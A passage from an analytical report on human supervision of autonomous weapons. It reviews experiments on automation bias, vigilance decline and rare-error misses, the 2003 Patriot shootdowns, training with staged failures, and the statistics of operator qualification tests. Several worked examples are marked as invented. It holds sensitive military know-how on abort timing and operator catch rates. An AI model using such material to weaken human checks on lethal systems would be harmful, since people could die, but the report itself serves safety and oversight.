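| 10 | 5 | 60% | 30% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 10 | 30% | 15% | 1.7% |

The designers could instead make every munition wait for approval. Unchecked errors would then do no harm, but with 20 munitions, 70% of the proposed attacks would never happen. Commanders would be under pressure to shorten the checks, and *c* would fall again.

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) used a simulation to test how many in-flight cruise missiles one person could supervise and redirect to new targets. Participants did about as well with 12 missiles as with 8, but clearly worse with 16. The limit for another weapon will depend on how often it needs attention and how long each check takes.

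Other tasks can reduce *c* even when a person supervises only one system. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while software monitored the engine instruments. When the software's reliability stayed constant, they noticed only about a third of its failures. When its reliability changed every few minutes, they noticed about 80%. With no other tasks, people noticed nearly all the failures even at constant reliability. The participants could catch the errors, but had turned their attention to work that seemed to need it more.

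### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to rely on a machine even when contrary evidence is in front of them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave one group of students in a simulated flight task both instruments and an automated aid that was usually right, and gave another group only the instruments. The aid failed to announce some events that were visible on the instruments. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, while students without it responded to 97%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments contradicted it and they had been told that the instruments were always correct.

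For wrong recommendations, *c* was therefore only about 35%, despite reliable evidence on the same screen. A Patriot crew had less evidence to work with, because the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the computer's error. Students in a simulator lack a soldier's training, but they also don't expect a missile to hit them if they hesitate.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft. Participants then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most.

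Horowitz and Kahn studied members of the public and compared people with different backgrounds instead of teaching them about AI. The results therefore don't prove that a short course would make soldiers trust a machine too much, but they are a good reason to test whether it would. The participants in Nguyen and colleagues' drone study had experience with AI but still often gave up correct judgements when the software contradicted them.

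### Loss of vigilance

A supervisor may also not be watching closely when an error occurs. The general who asked Hawley to study the Patriot shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

After the Royal Air Force noticed that radar operators missed more submarines late in their watch, Norman Mackworth measured this decline in the 1940s. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face, and had to press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26–28% in each later half-hour.

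Most of the decline in detection came within the first hour, so changing operators every four hours would do little to prevent it. A real display is more interesting than Mackworth's clock and may sound an alarm, but an alarm helps only with errors that the machine can detect. Mackworth's volunteers also had 12 double steps to find every half-hour, whereas an air-defence crew may go for weeks without seeing a wrong engagement.

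### Loss of situational awareness

An operator can be alert and still lack situational awareness, which means perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and foreseeing what will happen next. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready was paying attention, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether relying on automation leaves people less able to take over when it fails. Volunteers made navigation decisions for car journeys at five levels of automation, from none to full. The automation then failed, and they had to decide alone. People who had used full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had perceived the basic facts about equally well but understood less of what those facts meant. The effect was smaller at the intermediate levels, where people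 still took part in the decisions.

A clear display may not be enough. A supervisor who has only watched a munition search for 20 minutes may know its position and fuel level but not have thought about why it didn't attack the last three vehicles. If it then dives at the fourth, the supervisor has to work this out in the few seconds left to stop the attack.

### Rare errors

People are also more likely to miss rare things, even when they are alert and have time to look. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, as a baggage screener searches for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who rarely find anything learn to stop searching sooner and to answer "no" more readily.

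A supervisor searches for the machine's errors, so a more reliable machine may make each remaining error harder to catch. The experiment's figures can serve as a rough illustration:

| Machine's error rate (*p*) | Errors the supervisor misses (1 − *c*) | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% |

Improving the machine still helps, because the remaining error rate falls in every row. But a tenfold cut in the machine's error rate, from 10% to 1%, reduces the remaining errors only about fivefold.

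This effect makes it easy for testers to overestimate a supervisor. To save time, they might plant errors in 10% of the trials, find that operators catch 84% of them, and assume the same catch rate for a weapon that errs 1% of the time. They would then expect a remaining error rate of 0.16%, about half the figure in the table. Testers who measure *c* at the true rate need about 10,000 trials to show operators 100 errors.

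The strength of the effect varies by task. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that it largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses in simple searches are hasty key presses. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that the effect persisted in searches of luggage X-rays even when people could correct their answers. Judging a doubtful target on a blurred infrared image is probably more like the luggage task. Even if it isn't, an operator can't correct a mistake after an interceptor has hit an aircraft.

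### Overriding a system that is right

Distrust can be just as dangerous as too much trust. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that an incoming ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission, so the rule practically took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that needed intercepting.

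People also overreact to a machine's errors. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Telling them why it might make mistakes restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

Scharre cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example of pilots who trusted automation too little. The case fits only partly, because the autopilot had already disconnected when the pilots made their fatal mistakes. A better reason for caution is that people make many mistakes without automation. In 1994, American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

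Suppose a machine correctly classifies 98% of tracks as friendly or hostile and an operator 90%, with independent errors. Only the operator is right on 1.8% of tracks and only the machine on 9.8%, so when they disagree, the machine is right about 84% of the time. An operator who overrode it at every disagreement would raise the error rate from 2% to 10%. Holding fire when they disagree could still make sense if attacking a friendly track would be much worse than failing to attack a hostile one.

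An override is easiest to justify when the operator knows something the machine doesn't take into account. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought an American first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable reason for doubt, since their battery was largely cut off from information about other aircraft in the area.

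## Training and qualifying operators and commanders

Stanislav Petrov could doubt his warning system because he knew what a real American attack would probably look like. Most operators will need training to know their own weapon and its errors that well. Experiments suggest such training works better when trainees see the machine fail than when an instructor tells them it might. But the benefit seems limited to the kinds of failure they have seen.

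### What the operator must be able to do

An operator who supervises munitions that hunt tanks over farmland needs five abilities (the details are invented):

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| State the operating envelope | Says without notes that the munition failed in snow and that nobody has tested it in fog |
| Notice when the weapon is leaving it | Sees a fog bank ahead on the video |
| Recognise its typical errors | Knows that it confuses a certain combine harvester with a tank |
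| Decide in the time available | Identifies the harvester a few seconds into the dive |
| Stop the weapon | Sends the abort command and knows what to do if the munition doesn't respond |

Operators often have less time to abort an attack than the length of the dive suggests. Suppose a munition's dive takes ten seconds, the video reaches the operator one second late, the abort command takes another second to arrive, and the munition can no longer turn away in the last three seconds. The operator then has five seconds to recognise the target and abort. Someone who needs six seconds to recognise that the target is a harvester may get a perfect score on a written test but would still abort too late to save it.

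Practice can somewhat shorten the time people take to decide. If most people need 20 seconds, the designers have to change the weapon, for example by making it circle once more before it dives. The extra circle gives a real tank more time to drive away or shoot back.

### What the commander must know

The commander who authorises the munition has more time than the operator but can't see what it will meet. She has to compare the mission with the conditions on the certificate and know which of those conditions the tests covered well. She needs an estimate of the ratio of civilian vehicles to tanks, since this largely determines the share of attacks that will be correct. She also has to know how many munitions one operator can check, what the munitions do if the radio link fails, and that copies of the same software may all make the same mistake.

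The Department of Defense warns that when a mission changes, commanders may use a system that is unfit for the new task or fail to use one that would do it well. Commanders therefore need practice with both plans they should approve and plans they should refuse. For example, a commander who has learned to check only the limits on area, weather and time would approve a plan that meets those limits but uses an untested software version.

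### Why drills were not enough for Patriot crews

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a US Army board of inquiry criticised the crews' training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) explain in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* why drills suit only part of the work. Setting up a launcher takes the same steps in the same order every time, so soldiers can learn it by repetition. An air battle has no fixed order of steps, and different sequences can lead to the same good result. A trainee can perform every checklist task correctly without understanding what is happening in the air.

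The board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The crews had some reason to feel ready, because their units had tested them on the same drills they had trained on.

Automation also makes the job harder to learn. People who control a simple system by hand can progress from easy tasks to difficult ones, but an automated system does the easy tasks itself. It also filters the data before the crew see it, so beginners may never learn which signs distinguish an aircraft from a missile. Hawley and colleagues ask whether operators should first learn on less automated equipment, but leave the answer to future research.

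Their alternative to drills starts with an analysis of the decisions that operators face. Instructors write scenarios that force trainees to make those decisions. An expert coaches the trainees closely and explains afterwards why each decision was good or bad. Once trainees have mastered normal operations, they face confusing scenarios with surprises. They finish when they reach the required standard, however long that takes.

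Hawley and colleagues warn against simply adding the 2003 incidents to the course, because the next failure will probably be different. Trainees also start to recognise a scenario after about three uses and play to win it instead of learning from it, so instructors need a steady supply of new ones.

The biggest change they suggest is more time. They compared how long people in similar jobs took to qualify:

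| Job (around 2005) | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for en-route flights | 28–40 months |

Hawley and colleagues also cite an estimate that even an entry-level expert in a complex activity needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that longer training prevents wrong engagements. The Israeli path includes leadership courses and long periods in junior posts, and there are no error rates to compare with the training times. Hawley and colleagues don't claim that either the Israelis or the air traffic controllers have found the right length.

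By 2017 the Army had adopted some of this. Hawley reported that the Army accepted Patriot could be wrong, had added incidents like those of 2003 to the course, and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But training had not become much longer, and operators still moved to other posts before they were fully proficient.

### Practice with staged failures

Training with staged failures might go as follows:

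1. Trainees learn to identify targets from the sensor picture alone.
2. The instructor switches on the weapon's labels and explains its known errors.
3. During an otherwise normal mission, the simulator makes one of these errors without warning.
4. The instructor replays the mission at once and points out the evidence that was on the screen.
5. Later missions contain other kinds of error, with longer periods of correct performance between them.

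Experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested how much it helps to experience an error rather than only hear about it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. Software raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. All the students first learned to find faults by hand and were warned that the software might fail. For half of them, the software also failed during training. It raised no alarm for two of ten faults, and the experimenter told these students afterwards how many they had detected.

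In the test that followed, the software worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% also overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. When the software later missed another fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the second had from training, but with a weapon, that failure could be a strike on an ambulance.

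The benefit didn't extend to other kinds of error. At the end of the test, the software raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. Across both groups, 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, and those who had experienced missed alarms did no better. In an earlier experiment by the same group of researchers, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch the system more closely between alarms.

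Instructors have to stage failures of every function the operator supervises, because someone who has practised stopping attacks on harvesters may still trust the munition's position display when an enemy is faking the satellite signals.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 students. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and everyone received one at the end. Only 4.5% of those with the earlier experience followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. The number of correct diagnoses since the start also varied:

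| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all the difference came from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses. After 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, the two groups performed almost alike. The numbers are too small to prove that the benefit fades, but the result is a good reason to repeat the training and to test operators weeks later instead of the same afternoon.

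Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five seem not to have taken in what they were looking at. Telling these students to check their instruments wouldn't have helped much. An instructor could instead require trainees to say what they see ("four wheels, no turret") before they accept the weapon's label for a target. This seems sensible, but neither experiment tested it.

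Both experiments used students who had spent a few hours with a simulated spacecraft. The results are fairly good evidence that experiencing a failure changes behaviour more than a warning does, but the percentages may be quite different for soldiers supervising a weapon.

### Feedback that calibrates trust

Staged failures can also make people distrust a machine that usually works. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students' trust fell sharply after one wrong diagnosis and recovered only slowly as the software gave correct ones. Trainees therefore need feedback, for each condition, on how often the weapon is right and how often they relied on it.

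Suppose a trainee reviews 100 proposed attacks on bare ground and 100 in snow (the numbers are invented):

| Condition | Attacks that were correct | Attacks the trainee allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare ground | 98 | 74 |
| Snow | 50 | 74 |

The trainee trusted the weapon too little on bare ground, where she stopped at least 24 correct attacks, and too much in snow, where she allowed at least 24 wrong ones. An instructor who reports only the totals would miss both problems. The trainee allowed 148 attacks, the same as the total number of correct attacks, so on average her trust looks perfect.

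Hawley and colleagues call the aim of such feedback situation-specific trust. Operators can learn it only if developers are honest about where the weapon fails and testers have measured its performance in each condition. Even then, Hawley and colleagues aren't sure that well-prepared operators can tell in combat when to trust the weapon. They also cite research suggesting that a machine that is right less than 75% of the time can be worse than no machine. If that holds for target recognition, and a recogniser is that unreliable in snow, an army should exclude snow from the operating envelope rather than train operators to compensate.

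The feedback also has to count correct attacks that the trainee stopped. If instructors criticise only missed errors, trainees will learn to stop everything.

### The edge of the envelope and taking over

To teach trainees to notice when the weapon is leaving its operating envelope, instructors can start a scenario well inside it and slowly change one condition. For example, they might thicken fog until visibility drops from 10 km to 1 km, and ask the trainee to recall the munition before visibility falls below the weapon's limit. If the limit is 3 km, a trainee who acts at 2 km is too late, and one who acts at 8 km gives up a mission that could have continued. Later scenarios can combine fog with jamming or a busy road. The simulated recogniser has to get worse in fog as the real one does, or trainees will learn the wrong signs.

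Instructors can simulate only the faults they know about, and those faults become routine with enough repetition. Hawley observed that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of Patriot's software, particularly when events departed from the script. This suggests that crews had learned to handle specific incidents better than surprises. Instructors should therefore reserve some kinds of failure for the final test.

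Operators also need practice in taking over from the machine. After 20 quiet minutes, an instructor can freeze the simulation, blank the screen and ask where each munition is, which vehicles it has ignored and what it will probably do next. The simulation then resumes with a failure, and the instructor times how long the trainee takes to respond correctly. Regular sessions with the automation switched off help operators keep their manual skills. The students in both Berlin experiments had learned to find faults by hand before they used the software, so operators who have only ever used the software may do worse than those students.

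Some of this practice doesn't need a full simulator. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop program that US Army researchers developed to give less experienced Patriot crews practice in complex firing decisions.

### Team drills

After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, the US Navy spent more than ten years studying how its crews make decisions. Hawley and colleagues report that the Navy concluded training must teach crews to adapt to ambiguous situations and must cover the whole team as well as each member. They recommend methods that airlines use to train crews to share information and to question a captain who may be wrong.

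A team drill might give one crew member a fact that contradicts the machine's output, such as a flight plan for a friendly aircraft. The instructor then observes whether that person speaks up and whether the officer in charge listens. Another drill could use ambiguous orders, like the one to bring the launchers to ready, and teach crews to say what an order will make the weapon do before carrying it out.

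Adding a second operator may not catch more errors. If two operators would each catch half of a weapon's errors, together they catch 75% when they work independently, but only 50% when the second trusts the first's judgment. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews missed as many events and followed as many wrong recommendations as people working alone. The participants were students, so trained crews might do better, but armed forces should measure how many more errors a second operator catches before treating that person as an additional safeguard.

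### What instruction doesn't remove

The same experiment also tested instruction about automation bias. The instruction led people to follow fewer wrong recommendations, but it did not reduce the number of events they missed when the machine failed to report them.

Experience doesn't fully protect operators either. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), professional airline pilots also missed events that the automation didn't report, and shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Some later remembered other signs of fire that had not been present in the simulation. Debriefings that rely on operators' memories can therefore mislead instructors, who need recordings of what was on the screen.

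The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes these errors to an interaction between the person, the situation and the machine. If this is right, training directly changes only the person. An operator who has learned to check each target carefully will still miss errors when 20 munitions propose attacks at once. Assigning each operator fewer munitions might then help more than another week of training.

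Training can't fix a badly designed control system. Patriot's automatic mode was all-or-nothing, and no course could have given crews more influence over it. Hawley wants developers to try out prototypes with expert crews early, while there is still time to change the design.

### A qualification test

Suppose an army wants to show with 95% confidence that an operator catches at least 90% of a weapon's errors. By the zero-failure formula, the operator has to catch 29 out of 29 staged errors, because someone who catches exactly 90% would do this only 4.7% of the time.

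The test also needs correct attacks, or a candidate could pass by stopping everything. If one proposal in ten is wrong, the test needs 261 correct attacks alongside the 29 errors. To show with 95% confidence that the operator stops fewer than 10% of correct attacks, the army can allow the operator to stop at most 17 of them. At 20 seconds per proposal, the test takes about 97 minutes, so examiners should split it into several sessions.

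Many good operators fail this test. Someone who catches 98% of errors has only a 56% chance of catching all 29. Using 46 errors and allowing one miss raises the chance of passing to 77% without weakening the claim. Unlimited retakes weaken it, because an operator who catches exactly 90% of errors has a 21% chance of passing the 29-error test at least once in five attempts.

The staged errors also have to vary in kind. An operator who stops 29 attacks on the same kind of harvester has not shown that they would stop an attack on an ambulance. Showing that an operator stops at least 90% of each of five kinds of error would take 145 staged errors, 29 of each kind.

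A more serious problem is that errors are far more frequent in the test than in the field. Candidates know that errors are coming and find one every few minutes, so they keep searching. If rare errors are as easy to miss as the rare tools in the search experiment, an operator who catches 93% of errors in the test may catch only 70% on duty.

Testing operators at the real error rate is slow. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, an operator has to judge 2,900 proposals to encounter 29 errors, which takes 97 hours at one proposal every two minutes. A reasonable compromise is to use a test with more frequent errors to reject people who lack the skill, and to measure performance on duty separately. Airports do something similar when software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards.

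An air-defence unit could insert one simulated error per operator per week. With 40 operators, this gives about 2,000 results a year, enough to estimate well how often the unit catches errors, although each operator contributes only about 50. The launchers must not be able to fire at simulated tracks, and operators must not get used to dismissing a strange track as another test.

Qualifications should also expire. Hawley and colleagues report that Israeli Patriot operators take regular practical exams and automatically lose their alert status if they fail. American air traffic controllers who move to another centre have to repeat their on-the-job training there, although experienced ones may finish sooner. An army could apply the same rule to operators who move to a new theatre. After a software update, operators need at least a short test on the errors that have changed.

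Commanders could take a shorter test in which they approve or refuse mission plans and predict what the weapon will do, as in the prediction test for users.

### Courses and career fields in 2025 and 2026

Armed forces are creating specialist careers for people who work with drones and robots. The US Navy introduced an enlisted career field for robotics specialists in 2024. On 1 October 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the Army to expand its career fields for uncrewed systems and robotics, according to National Law Review. The Senate committee's defence bill would give a new command for robotic and autonomous systems its own career fields. These changes could help with Hawley's complaint that operators move on too soon, but armies would still have to decide what to teach their specialists.

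Most of the new courses seem to concentrate on flying. In August 2025, for example, the US Army started a three-week course at Fort Rucker on using small drones in combat. Ukraine has unrivalled experience of drone warfare, but a pilot still chooses the target in nearly all of its systems. Graduates of these courses know a great deal about jamming, batteries and weather, which also matters for autonomous weapons. But learning to steer a single drone towards a target does little to prepare them to supervise ten drones that choose their own targets.

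Telle's order also calls for faster fielding of several autonomous systems, including combat vehicles and weapons for indirect or long-range fire, by fiscal year 2028, which ends that September. An officer who started training in October 2026 and took as long as an Israeli Patriot officer would qualify in May 2029. The Army may not need that much training for every system, but it will have to show that shorter courses are enough.

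Public rules give little help in judging whether training is adequate. Directive 3000.09 requires training that lets operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. It doesn't set a minimum number of training hours, the share of errors an operator must catch, or how often operators must be retested. Neither do the training provisions in the December 2025 Geneva draft. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its models and measures of how people work with autonomous systems "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Each programme therefore has to set its own pass mark, and the people running it may be tempted to choose one that their operators already reach.

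Operational tests can provide some evidence of whether the training is good enough. American law defines them as realistic field tests of whether a weapon is suitable for "typical military users". This excludes the manufacturer's engineers, but a typical crew may still receive weeks of special preparation before the test. If a weapon proposes wrong attacks in 2% of cases and the specially prepared crew catches 90% of them, the remaining error rate in the test will be 0.2%. If crews with only the normal course catch 60%, the rate in service will be 0.8%. Testers should therefore choose crews at random from those that have completed the normal course, and report how long ago they finished it.

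### When the weapon is faster than any operator

Some attacks leave operators no time for supervision, however well trained they are. Suppose a radar detects a missile 30 km away, approaching at 1,000 metres a second. If the defenders have to fire before it is within 15 km, they have 15 seconds. If eight missiles arrive together, an operator has less than two seconds for each. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack requires a high level of automation, and that operators who insist on controlling each shot could be overwhelmed.

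He is also sceptical about human supervision in slower situations. After more than 35 years of work on Patriot, he writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for supervising such a system, and that it may be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision. But he still considers expertise essential, because an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

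One reply is that human judgement then moves to the decision to activate the weapon. Suppose a ship's gun in automatic mode wrongly fires at one in 500 friendly helicopters that come within range, and six pass every hour. If the captain leaves it in automatic mode for 24 hours, the chance of at least one wrong engagement is about 25%. If she activates it only for ten minutes after a warning of an attack, about one helicopter passes and the chance is 0.2%. With the gun in automatic mode for the full 24 hours, a supervisor would have to stop more than 99% of the wrong engagements to reduce the risk as much.

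This is a good answer for a ship's gun if the captain usually gets a warning. If she doesn't, she could lose the ship while waiting for one. Activation is also a much weaker safeguard for a munition that searches for two hours, because the commander's information gets older while the munition flies.

The argument from speed is also weaker for that munition, because its designers largely decide how quickly it attacks, whereas a ship has to stop an incoming missile before it hits. If the radio link works, the designers can make the munition wait for an operator when it finds a parked lorry. They may prefer not to, because waiting exposes the munition and lets moving targets escape, but they can't claim that supervision is impossible.

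A trained operator may prevent later wrong shots even when nobody can stop the first. If a gun fires at a new target every 20 seconds and the operator takes 50 seconds to recognise that the targets are friendly aircraft, the gun will already have fired three times, but the operator could still prevent the fourth shot. Crews should therefore practise switching the automatic mode off under pressure at least as often as they practise switching it on.
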